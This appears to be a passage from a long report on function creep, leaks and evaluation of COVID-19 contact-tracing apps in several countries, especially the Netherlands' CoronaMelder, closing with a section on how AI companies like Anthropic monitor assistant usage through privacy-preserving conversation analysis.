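People whose contact data ends up with the police may never find out, whereas employees know when a manager pressures them to install an app or switch it off. Critics had warned about this kind of function creep before launch, and a small number of cases did come to light.

### Singapore: a promise the law did not back

The team behind TraceTogether promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing, and politicians repeated the promise. In May 2020, police investigating a murder tried to use the app's data but found nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app, according to *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle* (2021), an article in ETHOS, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College.

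The public learned of this more than seven months later, after Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, asked whether police could use the data. Tan (2021) replied for the home affairs ministry on 4 January 2021 that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. Under the code, as quoted in Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*, an officer who considers data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation can order anyone with access to it to produce a copy.

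Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the app, said he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. Malay Mail (2021) reported that he later told parliament he had been so taken with the system's ingenuity that he was blindsided. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) thought the bigger question was why nobody else in government had acted in all those months.

On 8 January the government admitted its error in Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), but it did not restore the original promise. On 1 February it introduced an urgent bill that allowed police to use personal contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. The limit also covered SafeEntry, the compulsory venue check-in system,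 and BluePass, a tracing device for migrant workers. *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill* (Fan, 2021) reported that the opposition Progress Singapore Party wanted the government to keep its first promise. Other members asked what would happen to the data if prosecutors later reduced a serious charge to a minor one.

The new law gave users less protection than ministers had promised them, but more than they had actually had under the code.

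### Germany: a guest list in Mainz

Germany's official app stored no names, but many restaurants used Luca, a private check-in app. Guests entered their contact details once and scanned a QR code at each venue. From November 2020, federal law allowed such records to be used only for contact tracing. Luca also encrypted its guest lists so that nobody could read one unless the health office and the venue both agreed, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022).

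On the night of 29 to 30 November 2021, a man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz and later died. To find witnesses, police asked the local health office for the Luca list, with the prosecutors' agreement. Murphy (2022), in *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, cites reports that the office simulated an infection at the venue to get the list. The office sent police a spreadsheet with the details of 48 people, and officers contacted some of them. Police also copied 21 paper forms that other guests had filled in, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), the annual report of the state's data protection authority. Early news stories and the authority's first press release mentioned only 21 people.

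Journalists exposed the case in early January 2022, about five weeks after the man's fall. Prosecutors apologised to the people involved (IAPP, *Police use COVID-19 tracking data to identify witnesses*, 2022). The data protection authority opened proceedings on 11 January. Its head, Dieter Kugelmann, said that the prosecutors and the health office had evidently either not known the law or disregarded it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). The authority found the access unlawful and lodged a formal objection with the state's justice ministry.

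The chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022), the justice minister told the state parliament that the office considered the access lawful, and offered to give its reasons only in a closed session. The office had also reviewed four other cases since the law changed, all involving paper lists. It approved access in three of them, two attempted killings in Trier and a gang theft in Neuwied, after weighing the seriousness of the crime against the guests' privacy. It rejected the fourth, which concerned a sexualised insult to a waitress. Unlike the data protection authority, which treated the statute as a flat ban, the prosecutors treated it as one consideration among several.

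Nobody knows how many such requests there were. Luca's operator said it often received them from law enforcement and routinely refused. Berlin's government kept no statistics on them, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022). An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Luca-App* said Bavarian police had already used paper contact lists for unrelated investigations in 2020, and did not rule out similar use of Luca data.

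### Australia: data swept up by intelligence agencies

Australia had the strictest law of the five countries. It permitted the use of COVIDSafe data for contact tracing and for enforcing that same law, and made most other uses a crime. Intelligence agencies still collected some of the data. The inspector-general who oversees six of these agencies called the collection incidental, meaning that the data came with other data the agencies were lawfully collecting. The law permitted such collection. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* gives executing warrants as an example. An agency that copies everything on a suspect's phone may also copy the app's records.

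The inspector-general found no evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used the data. *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020* (Falk, 2020), the privacy commissioner's first half-yearly report, published this finding, so the public learned of it within six months. The inspector-general then planned inspections to verify that the agencies had deleted the data. Two years later, the commissioner's last report, *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (Falk, 2022), again reported no evidence of deliberate targeting or use, and added that the agencies were taking reasonable steps to quarantine and delete any data they found.

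Complaints would not have revealed any of this, because someone whose phone an agency has copied has little chance of noticing. The commissioner received 11 enquiries and no complaints about the app in its first six months. Outsiders cannot inspect the agencies themselves, so they still have to trust the inspector-general's unclassified summary.

### China: red codes for bank depositors

Chinese cities controlled movement with health codes, which appeared on people's phones in green, yellow or red according to their supposed infection risk. People with a red code had to quarantine and could not enter buildings or use public transport. ETHOS cites a New York Times analysis, which found that one such system sent users' locations to a server and shared data with the police.

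In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand savings that the banks had frozen since April. Their health codes turned red when they scanned a venue code in the city, although many had come from places without recent cases. The depositors noticed at once, compared their experiences online and told journalists. On 22 June the city's discipline commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 871 had not come to Zhengzhou but had scanned a picture of a code. The commission punished five officials.

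The officials entered a false health status without having to read anyone's health data, and the system then restricted the depositors' movements as designed. The Mainz health office reportedly did something similar when it simulated an infection.

### India: a tracing app becomes a health-records service

Besides location and Bluetooth contacts, Aarogya Setu collected each user's name, phone number, gender, travel history and smoking habits. A May 2020 government order limited use of the data to health responses and was to expire after six months unless the government extended it. In February 2022 the government connected the app to its national digital health programme, so that users could create a health account number and link their medical records to it.

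The government announced the new service itself, and users could choose whether to create an account. This was still function creep, because many people had installed the app when its purpose was to trace an epidemic and their employers were required to make them install it. The new service reused the app and its huge user base more than the old contact data. In 2023 the government told parliament that it had switched off contact tracing in the app and deleted the tracing data.

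The Ada Lovelace Institute also listed the sale of contact-tracing app data to third parties in the United States among its examples of reuse.

### A leak on Android phones

Apple and Google had promised that exposure notification codes would stay on the phone unless a user tested positive and agreed to share them. But on Android phones, Google's software also wrote the codes a phone sent and received to the system log, a running record engineers use to find faults. Hundreds of apps preinstalled by manufacturers and their partners could read this log, though ordinary apps cannot.

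Researchers at AppCensus, a company that tests apps for privacy problems, found the flaw and told Google in February 2021, about nine months after the system's release. The Markup, an American news site, reported it in late April. The Dutch health ministry then suspended CoronaMelder's warnings, at first for 48 hours, while it checked whether Google had fixed the flaw.

This was a leak rather than function creep, because nobody is known to have put the codes to a new use, whereas the Mainz police did so with the guest list. A programming mistake exposed the codes, and AppCensus found no evidence that any app had collected them. The codes were random, but a company that knew who owned a phone could have compared its codes with the published keys of infected users, and might have learned that the owner had tested positive. If a company had done that, the leak would have led to function creep.

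The two problems also need different remedies. Google could fix the leak with an update, but no update would have stopped the Mainz police, because Luca released the list as it was designed to do for a real infection.

### The cases compared

| Case | Promise | What happened | Who found out | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, TraceTogether | Ministers: contact tracing only | Police sought data in a murder case | A member of parliament, by asking | Over seven months | Law limiting police use to seven categories of serious offence |
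| Germany, Luca | Federal law: contact tracing only | Police obtained 48 guests' details | Journalists | About five weeks | Formal objection by the data protection authority; prosecutors judged the access lawful |
| Australia, COVIDSafe | Federal law: contact tracing only, with criminal penalties | Intelligence agencies collected data incidentally, with no known use | The inspector-general | Up to six months | Inspections and deletion |
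| China, Henan health codes | Colour reflects infection risk | Officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors | The depositors | Days | Five officials punished |
| India, Aarogya Setu | Health responses to the epidemic | Government added a health-records service | Nobody had to; the government announced it | None | Tracing switched off, data deleted according to the government |
| Android flaw (a leak) | Codes stay on the phone | Preinstalled apps could read the codes | Outside researchers | About nine months, then two more before publication | Repair by Google; Dutch warnings suspended |

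### What made reuse possible

Police could use the Luca list because it contained names and someone could decrypt it. The CCC, a German hackers' association, had objected in 2021 that Luca stored every check-in centrally. TraceTogether was less exposed because it kept contact logs on users' phones until someone tested positive, but the government could still link the codes in a log to names. Its design would therefore have let police use the log on a suspect's phone, but the suspect in the murder case did not have the app.

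Police access to the data depended as much on general police powers as on how the data was stored. TraceTogether's promise came from the app's team and from ministers, and it could not override the Criminal Procedure Code. Only another act of parliament could do that, and few countries passed such a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most of the 34 countries it studied governed the apps under existing laws, which were not always comprehensive.

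Germany had passed a law limiting contact records to infection control, but the police in Mainz obtained a list anyway. A legal ban works only if the officials who handle the data know about it and accept it. After the Mainz case, the chief prosecutors sent circulars explaining when staff could lawfully access contact records. Berlin's police had also told all their departments that the records were only for infection control. An operator can also protect the data by refusing requests, but in Mainz the police went to the health office, which could start the decryption.

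Access also depended on time, because nobody can obtain data that was never collected or has already been deleted. ETHOS reported that TraceTogether deleted data after 25 days and the Apple and Google system after 14, so a detective reopening a year-old case would have found no data from that time in either. Ending collection also limits access. Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes Mainz, stopped requiring restaurants to record guests in early February 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca. Its justice minister then told parliament that he expected no further misuse because nobody was collecting the data any more.

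### What decentralised storage prevents, and what it leaves open

Even an order to hand over everything on the Dutch ministry's server would have given police nothing they could use to identify people who had sat near a particular train passenger, because the server held only random keys. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) discussed the misuse of data in Mainz and noted that police could not have abused the Apple and Google system in the same way because it does not track locations.

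Several other routes remained:

- Police who seized and unlocked two phones within 14 days could in principle compare the codes that one had received with the keys stored on the other, and so show that the phones had been near each other. They would need both phones and the technical means to extract the data.
- A venue check-in feature creates its own record of who was where. If it stores names on a server, as Luca did, the privacy of the Bluetooth system beside it does not help.
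- Codes can leak through the phone's operating system, as they did on Android.
- Health services keep ordinary records about the same people. In January 2021 the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that people were selling personal details from the databases that the health services used for testing and manual contact tracing. CoronaMelder's careful design could not protect those records.

With decentralised storage, an official could still enter a false infection, but this would be far less useful because the people nearby would receive a warning on their own phones and the official would not learn who they were.

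### Who deleted the data and who kept the system

Australia documented its deletion of contact-tracing data best. After the government retired COVIDSafe in August 2022, the privacy commissioner confirmed that the health department had deleted all data from the national store as soon as reasonably practicable.

In earlier checks, the commissioner had also identified a privacy risk at the three state and territory health authorities that had accessed data in the national store. They copied the data into paper or electronic records, and deleting the national store does not delete those copies.

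Singapore deleted its detailed records, and Norway deleted the data from its first app. The Netherlands had little to delete because the keys on its server were only useful for two weeks.

Governments and companies can keep an app or its servers after deleting the data. India kept its app but said it had not kept the data. Luca's operator turned its app into a payment service for restaurants in 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that in many countries the supporting infrastructure, such as login services and data storage, was still in place in 2023, and warned that governments could easily restart or repurpose it. An end date that covers only the data does not prevent this.

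### Was police use worth the cost in trust?

Singapore's government gave the best argument for letting police use the data. It said that denying them all access after a serious crime would be against the public interest, because the data might help to catch the offender and protect others. In TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021), Balakrishnan called it unconscionable to hinder police work. Few people would want a murderer to go free to keep a list of Bluetooth contacts private, and police can already use phone records and bank data in such cases.

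The known results are modest, however. The Singapore police learned nothing useful from the app in the murder case. ETHOS cites two computer scientists who argued that TraceTogether data would not help investigators much. A criminal who knows that the police can read the data can leave the phone or token at home. Witnesses have no reason to do this, so the data is probably more useful for finding them, which was the aim in Mainz. Murphy reported that at least 21 guests were able to help the police there, although the investigation was still open in March 2022.

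In the case of the insulted waitress, police identified the suspect from the contact form he had filled in. Prosecutors then closed the case because they considered the data unusable.

The damage to trust is harder to establish. ETHOS reported that Singaporeans began to uninstall the app or leave their tokens at home after the disclosure, but gave no figures. The total number of users would not show the effect, because Singapore made the system compulsory at many venues a few months later. Some people also distrusted the system before the disclosure. More than 54,000 people had signed a petition against the token when the government introduced it in 2020.

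Some German politicians urged people to delete Luca, but compulsory guest registration ended a few weeks later, so I would not expect download or usage figures to show the scandal's effect separately.

 

Australia wrote its strict limits partly to encourage people to use COVIDSafe, yet most infected people in New South Wales had not used it. Legal protection alone evidently did not persuade people. Israel's experience suggests that police or security involvement does not always put people off. Its security agency, Shin Bet, traced contacts using a database of phone users it already held. ETHOS judged that Israelis seemed to accept this, arguably because the tracing worked and parliament had to approve it regularly.

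If a scandal led just one user in twenty to stop using the app, the share of encounters in which both people had it would fall by almost a tenth (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). A government that lets police use the data accepts that risk for everyone the app protects, in return for help in a few investigations. Singapore's ministers could have put that choice to parliament before the launch, so that people could consider it when deciding whether to install the app.

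## What did the monitoring catch, what did it miss, and what did it change?

A question from a member of parliament revealed the police use of contact-tracing data in Singapore, and journalists uncovered it in Mainz. Routine checks found neither case. Official monitoring worked better for small effects on many people, such as feeling obliged to install an app.

| Instrument | What it found first | What it could not show |
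|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | How many people felt obliged to use CoronaMelder, and where the feeling came from | Anything the questionnaire left out, such as pressure to switch the app off |
| Interviews | Delays in how Dutch health services handled users' keys | How common a problem was |
| Reporting line | Nothing; it recorded one possible case of misuse | Cases in which nobody called |
| Regulators and inspectors | Excessive data collection in Norway; intelligence agencies' collection in Australia | Exclusion, or pressure from employers |
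| Journalists | The Dutch ministry's e-mail about meal couriers; the guest list in Mainz | How often such things happened |
| Unions | Employers who told staff to switch the app off | How often it happened, especially among non-members |
| Usage counts | The fall in active tracing in England and Wales in 2021 | Who stopped, and why |
| Outside technical researchers | The leak on Android phones | How people used the app or felt about it |

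Journalists and unions were fast because people with a grievance already went to them. NRC published its story about the couriers three weeks after the ministry's e-mail. But journalists and unions depended on someone coming forward, and neither could tell how many employers were involved. A survey can measure that if its designers know what to ask.

Regulators and inspectors could demand access, so they could establish what Australian intelligence agencies held, which no journalist or survey could have done. But their powers mostly concerned personal data, and a bus company's circular to its drivers fell outside them.

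In the Dutch evaluation, questionnaires to health service staff gave no sign that CoronaMelder caused problems at work, but Ebbers and colleagues reported that the interviews confirmed this only in part. The interviewers concluded that the app did not fit well into contact tracing. Staff had to enter data in separate systems and processed users' keys late, which delayed warnings. People over 70 who tested positive said relatively often that nobody had asked them for their key, and here both the interviews and the staff questionnaires supported them. Some contact tracers said they skipped the question when the caller was old.

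In January 2021 the ministry also opened a bug bounty programme, inviting outsiders to compete to find security flaws. By late May they had found one low-risk problem, according to a letter to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2021). Researchers at an American company found the serious flaw of that spring, which was in Google's software.

### Measuring an app that collected almost nothing

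Dutch officials had designed the app so that they could not count its warnings. In the spring of 2022, senators asked how many there had been since the launch. Ernst Kuipers, who had succeeded De Jonge as health minister, could give only the number of people who had shared a positive test, 450,735 by 12 April, according to the Eerste Kamer.

Analysts at the health services' national association divided the number of people who booked a test after a warning in one week by the number of keys users had shared the week before. Ebbers and colleagues reported that this ratio stayed around 1 for most of the winter and rose from the middle of February 2021. It also tended to be higher in weeks when Google's mobility data showed more travel, which the analysts took as a sign that the app had more effect when people moved around more.

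However, the ratio depends on two unknowns, how many people each shared key warned and what share of them booked a test. If 41 percent of warned people booked one, a ratio of 1 means about 2.4 warnings per key. If 81 percent did, it means about 1.2. A rise in the ratio could come from a rise in either. In early February 2021 the government had also begun to let people get tested as soon as they received a warning, instead of waiting until the fifth day after the encounter. This could have raised the number of tests per key even if the number of warnings had not changed.

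Counting active users was easier. The ministry's server publishes lists of infected users' keys, and each active app downloads each list once, so the number of downloads of a list is roughly the number of active apps. Some apps skip days, for instance when the user pauses them, so the ministry averaged the count over two weeks. The ministry did not learn whose phones downloaded the lists.

Five other European countries also reported active-use figures, which the ministry compared. About 60 percent of downloads were still active in the Netherlands, 55 percent in Cyprus, 52 percent in Ireland and 34 percent in Poland. The countries counted active use in different ways, so the ranking means little. But in all six countries, downloads were much higher than active use.

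The server had been sending out the lists since the launch, so the ministry could probably have made this estimate in the autumn of 2020, but it did not publish one until May 2021. Privacy does not explain the delay, because the method it eventually used did not identify anyone.

Warnings are harder to count without reducing users' privacy. When a phone contacts a server about a warning, the server's operator learns that the phone's owner has probably been near an infected person. The British app worked this way, so researchers could estimate the total number of warnings. An operator can keep only the totals, but users have to trust it to discard the rest.

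The Dutch evaluators also did not count how many warnings were set off by someone on the other side of a wall or floor, because they thought this would take a very large experiment, out of proportion to its value. They could not check whether people got tested too soon after an encounter and received a falsely reassuring result, because the health services had the necessary data only from April 2021.

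Most people did not know how little data the app collected. In the LISS panel, 57 percent of users and 68 percent of non-users thought CoronaMelder tracked their location, and more than a third of users thought it stored their name or other personal details. Even so, 85 percent of users believed that the information in the app stayed strictly confidential, compared with 55 percent of non-users. Trust in the app apparently did not depend on understanding its design.

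### A comparison that ended in mid-2021

Until the spring of 2021, the health services could compare the app with manual tracing because they asked everyone who booked a test why they wanted one. The booking questions changed in mid-2021, and Kuipers told the senators that nobody could make the comparison for the period after that. Ebbers and colleagues had measured the app's effect during a lockdown and predicted that the app would add more once society reopened. Society reopened that summer, but without the comparison nobody could check the prediction in the same way.

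By 23 May 2021, 174,054 people had shared a key through the app and 188,927 had been tested after a warning, or 1.1 tests per key. Between then and 12 April 2022, about 277,000 more people shared a key, but only about 139,000 more were tested, or 0.5 per key. The app may have become less effective. But shops were selling home tests by then, and the health services' figures did not include anyone who used one after a warning. The figures cannot separate the two explanations.

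The warnings continued to reach people at risk. From December 2020 to April 2022, 158,939 people without symptoms were tested after a warning, and 9,360 of them (5.9 percent) were infected. The rate had been 3 to 5 percent in the weeks before May 2021, but far more people were infected in early 2022, so the rise is weak evidence about the app. Senators also asked whether the government had commissioned any more research on effectiveness after May 2021. In reply, Kuipers mentioned only continued attention to the factors associated with use.

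### Did privacy make the apps useless?

Some critics thought that governments had given up far too much for privacy. In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible*, law professors Bambauer and Ray (2020) argued that privacy concerns had ruined the American apps. Their main example was the app at the University of Arizona, where Bambauer taught, which they called "destined to be useless". They argued that it would seldom warn anyone, and that a student who was warned would learn the date of the encounter and a risk level, but not whether it happened indoors or whether the phone had been in another room. The university did not strongly urge anyone to use it.

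They would have built something different:

- An app that combined Bluetooth with location data, so that each could correct the other's errors.
- A central store of data under strict legal rules on purpose, access and transparency.
- Risk scores calculated by public health experts, who could also warn the contacts of a person's contacts.
- Incentives to join, such as a cash payment, or shops that required customers to run the app.

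They did not want a legal duty to install the app. But they thought that in an epidemic, individuals' control over their data should not block collective action, as long as the law limited the data to health purposes and ensured its destruction afterwards. Without such limits, they added, asking for consent would not protect people. They cited South Korea, which traced contacts with location data, card payments and security cameras. By the autumn of 2020 it had about 500 cases per million people, compared with more than 30,000 in the United States. They did not want to copy the Korean system in full, because officials had published the movements of infected people in such detail that others could identify some of them.

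Bambauer and Ray were replying to an article from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in which critics called the idea that apps could contribute much "implausible at best, and dangerous at worst". These critics did not think more data would have made the apps useful.

Later evidence went against Bambauer and Ray's central point. The app in England and Wales used the same Apple and Google system under the same restrictions, and even by the lowest estimate it prevented 108,000 cases by the end of 2020. Its users received their test results on their phones and could warn others at once without location data. Australia's app gave officials the phone numbers of contacts, but in New South Wales it found only 17 people whom tracers had missed. The Mainz police obtained guests' details even though Germany had the kind of law that Bambauer and Ray proposed, which limited the data to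 infection control.

The comparison with South Korea is also weak evidence of what a voluntary app could achieve with more data. South Korea differed from the United States in many ways besides its use of data, and its tracers used records that people had not chosen to provide.

But Bambauer and Ray were partly right. They complained that public fears no longer matched how the apps worked, and the Dutch beliefs about location tracking are an example. A central store would also have made evaluation far easier, because the Dutch researchers could have seen who received a warning and who then tested positive, without relying on people's memories. The British example suggests, however, that a central store isn't needed for most of this work, since evaluators there did it with anonymous daily packets and counts of warnings.

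The proposed incentives would also have been illegal in the Netherlands, where the law prohibited offering app users any advantage.

### No number that would have meant failure

Nobody had decided what result would be bad enough to stop CoronaMelder, so better measurements would not have settled whether to keep it. The senators asked whether the government had set quantitative criteria for effectiveness beforehand. Kuipers named two indicators but gave no target for either. One was the share of people who, without symptoms, booked a test after a warning, tested positive, and never heard from a contact tracer. The other was the share who booked a test after a warning but before a tracer had contacted them.

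The second indicator is also flawed because it can rise when tracers reach fewer people, which setting a target would have exposed. Suppose 100 people book a test after a warning, and tracers have already reached 23 of them. The indicator is 77 percent, the figure for May 2021. If the health services become overloaded and reach only five, it rises to 95 percent, although the app has not improved.

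The government had forecasts. Kuipers cited Oxford simulations that predicted some effect at 10 to 20 percent uptake, and a Utrecht study that found digital tracing was already more effective than conventional tracing at 20 percent. At the actual uptake of 16 percent, RIVM credited the app with about a twentieth of the effect of manual tracing, and the order of the steps in RIVM's model can hardly explain so wide a gap. If the ministry had made the Utrecht forecast a target, this result would have forced a discussion. Instead, the low figure had no formal consequence.

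In June 2021, eight months after the launch, the ministry's advisory committee on digital support observed in Begeleidingscommissie DOBC's *Advies 21* (2021) that a decision to stop would need a framework for weighing the app's advantages and disadvantages. According to a draft text in Ministerie van VWS's *Verbetering digitale ondersteuning/CoronaMelder*, the committee then listed these but refused to weight them or name a tipping point. It recommended keeping the app for the time being and using the coming months to debate the values involved. The caution is understandable, since nobody can say how much pressure on employees a prevented infection is worth. But even a threshold that required the minister to explain why the app should continue, rather than stopping it automatically, would have tied the evidence to the decision.

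The law's three-month limit did force the minister to give reasons, and the reasons varied:

- In March 2021 De Jonge proposed an extension because infections were still high, according to the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport.
- In June he cited the evaluation and the reopening of society.
- In September the ministry pointed to the reopening again, because people were meeting more often (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport).
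- In March 2022 Kuipers cited both high infections and recently relaxed rules.

High infections and greater freedom of movement are both sensible reasons for contact tracing, but together they covered nearly every stage of the epidemic. Senators from the Party for the Animals asked whether a 0.3 percent cut in the reproduction number could justify an extension. If any effect above zero was enough, they argued, the government could keep the app forever. Kuipers replied that this would conflict with the purpose of the temporary law, and that the government had to reassess the app's added value each time.

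He had just ended it, on 22 April 2022. The government had changed its quarantine advice for close contacts, so a warning no longer led to any advice. The health services had also stopped confirming positive home tests, which left far fewer results to share, and had scaled down manual tracing. Yet 81,854 people had shared a key in March, more than in any other month. The ministry stopped CoronaMelder because the services around it had been wound down, and would probably have done so even if no one had evaluated it.

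### How a felt obligation became "no unintended effects"

The June 2021 extension relied most directly on the evaluation, but one of the findings did not reach parliament. Ebbers and colleagues had listed the feeling of obligation as an unintended effect and mentioned it in their summary, along with false warnings through walls, which they could not rule out.

On 26 May the advisory committee and the two expert task forces gave their joint reaction, which the ministry published as *Duiding en standpunt naar aanleiding van evaluatierapport CoronaMelder* (Ministerie van VWS, 2021). They supported continued use of the app and did not mention the obligation. They advised against making effectiveness the main argument for the app, because it would compete with the arguments for vaccination. Instead, they recommended that the government emphasise that the app helped people return to normal life.

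Two days later De Jonge wrote to parliament. He accurately reported that the researchers had found no negative effects on general practices and no sign that users behaved more riskily. He also said they had found no negative effects on the health services, although the interviews had revealed delays there. He did not mention the obligation. He concluded that the app largely met its objectives and had "geen negatieve of onbedoelde effecten" (no negative or unintended effects), and gave this as a reason to extend the law. Earlier in the letter he had written that walls weakened Bluetooth signals but did not always stop them.

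The claim then reappeared in the ministry's draft text for its next letter and in the explanatory note to the decree that extended the law. In Staatsblad's *Besluit van 22 juni 2021, houdende de tweede verlenging* (2021), De Jonge attributed the claim to the evaluation itself.

Most of the people who felt obliged described a civic duty, which the minister could reasonably have called harmless or even welcome. He did not make that argument, and the effect would still have been unintended. The ministry published the full report, so any member of parliament could have compared it with the letter. But few people read a 53-page report when a minister has summarised it in a sentence, and nothing in that sentence suggested that pressure on users needed further attention.

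### What the findings did change

The evaluation had more influence on the app's performance. The researchers had repeatedly recommended letting users report a positive test themselves, without waiting for a phone call. De Jonge promised this in his May letter, and users could do so from October. He also promised publicity aimed at groups that seldom used the app. The app also began to refer users to quarantine coaches.

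User complaints about warnings that seemed to come from neighbours also led the ministry to include walls, floors and windows in its tests of a new version of Apple and Google's software. CoronaMelder switched to that version, which could also add up several short encounters with the same infected person on one day, on 17 May 2021. According to the ministry, obstacles about halved the chance of a false warning, and the new version was 5 to 10 percent more reliable overall.

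The quickest response followed the Android leak. On 28 April De Jonge informed parliament of the flaw by letter (Tweede Kamer, 2021) and suspended warnings that evening. Two days later, according to a further letter (Tweede Kamer, 2021), Google had acknowledged the mistake, and Dutch experts had tested the repaired versions and found the flaw gone. The estimated number of active apps fell slightly, from the upper end of 2.9 million to the lower end.

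Each of these changes made the app faster, more accurate or safer. The reports of pressure led to no comparable change, partly because the evaluators made recommendations about adoption, use, adherence and delay but suggested only further surveys on pressure. The ministry did commission a fifth round of the LISS panel, published in November 2021.

### Evaluators paid by the ministry

The Ministerie van VWS wanted the app to succeed and also paid the people who evaluated it. The money came from the app's own budget, according to the ministry's budget notes. Evaluators who depend on such a client may soften unwelcome results or avoid unwelcome questions. AcICT, the government's advisory body on IT projects, carried out a separate review that was mostly positive, according to the Tweede Kamer. But it examined how the ministry had developed the app, so it provided no second opinion on the social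 effects.

The results do not look softened. Ebbers and colleagues reported that the effect on the reproduction number was close to zero and that fewer than half of warned users always stayed home, and they included the feeling of obligation in their summary. An evaluator eager to please could have hidden all three findings. The minister's letter was less complete than the report he based it on, and independent funding would not have prevented that.

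The researchers' advice is a better reason for concern. They had found that people used the app more often if others around them did, or expected them to. So they recommended publicity to strengthen the impression that friends and family valued its use, and suggested focusing on success stories. This is ordinary advice for a health campaign, but 58 percent of users already felt obliged to use the app, and a stronger social norm would probably have increased that share. The team was measuring pressure on users while advising the ministry on how to raise uptake, and that advice could have added to the pressure.

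## Who monitors the social effects of AI systems now?

The Dutch health ministry paid the researchers who evaluated CoronaMelder but had almost no data to give them. By contrast, companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, hold millions of conversations in which people write about their work, health and relationships, but few outsiders can study them. Company staff therefore do much of the monitoring themselves. Governments have also begun to impose duties, but mainly to prevent accidents and security threats.

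### Three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguished three kinds of information that a monitor of AI would need:

- **Integration and usage:** which products contain an AI model, and which industries use them. The US Census Bureau collects some of this by surveying businesses.
- **Application use:** what people do with a product, as seen in its logs, in user feedback or in field tests.
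- **Impacts and incidents:** what happens to people as a result. Sources include incident reports, surveys of affected groups, and statistics on jobs and incomes.

They argued that governments should link the three. For example, business surveys might show that hundreds of firms screen CVs with the same AI system, and an incident report might show that the system marks down applicants with foreign names. Both would be needed to estimate how many applicants might have lost out.

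Different companies hold different parts of the data on how people use AI systems. OpenAI develops and runs ChatGPT's models and sells the product, so it can see all use of the product. When the language-learning company Duolingo built a feature on an OpenAI model, Duolingo saw how learners used it, and OpenAI owed Duolingo some confidentiality. Some developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. If a firm runs such a model on its own computers, nobody outside the firm receives usage data.

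*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) used the same three categories to describe current practice and found gaps in each. Researchers often have to reconstruct integration data from voluntary reports, surveys and public registers. Companies collect application data inconsistently and seldom in a standard form. Incident databases depend on voluntary reports and do not work together.

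### How Anthropic turns conversations into statistics

The best-documented method for studying application use is Anthropic's. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that lets the company's staff study conversations without reading them. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. Researchers draw a sample of conversations and write questions about them, such as what task the user wanted done.
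2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions, with instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software works out simple facts, such as the number of messages.
3. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations. Claude writes a title and a short description for each of the others.
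5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.

If 400 people in a sample ask how to care for an ageing parent, the researcher sees a group named for that topic and its share of the sample, but cannot open the conversations. If only a dozen people ask about a rare illness, their group never appears. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars, so a company can repeat the analysis often.

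The system can show uses that nobody thought to ask about. The Dutch household panel had no question about employers telling staff to switch CoronaMelder off, so it missed the practice. If many people complained to Claude about managers doing this, the system could group those conversations without anyone having looked for them. But it covers only what users type. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system may never have had a conversation with it, and people who cannot or will not use AI leave no records.

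To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Their system put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. The system sorts topics well, but the 94 percent does not carry over to harder questions, such as whether a user has come to depend on the assistant.

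Anthropic's best-known use of the method is its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work and other purposes. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. The questions covered the user's and the AI's skills, the difficulty of the task, how much Claude decided on its own, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Each early report relied on a single week of conversations. The March report used conversations from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026).

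For the June report, Anthropic (2026) began sampling some conversations every day, which shows changes over hours and seasons that a single week would hide. It also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude, drawing up to 20 sessions per person and leaving out anyone with fewer than five. It asked users about things that conversations rarely reveal, such as whether they expected to lose their jobs and whether they felt they were still learning. Anthropic stated that the respondents did not represent the general population. Only 12 percent were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees. The survey also left out people who had stopped using Claude, so its answers about jobs and skills come only from people who chose to keep using it.

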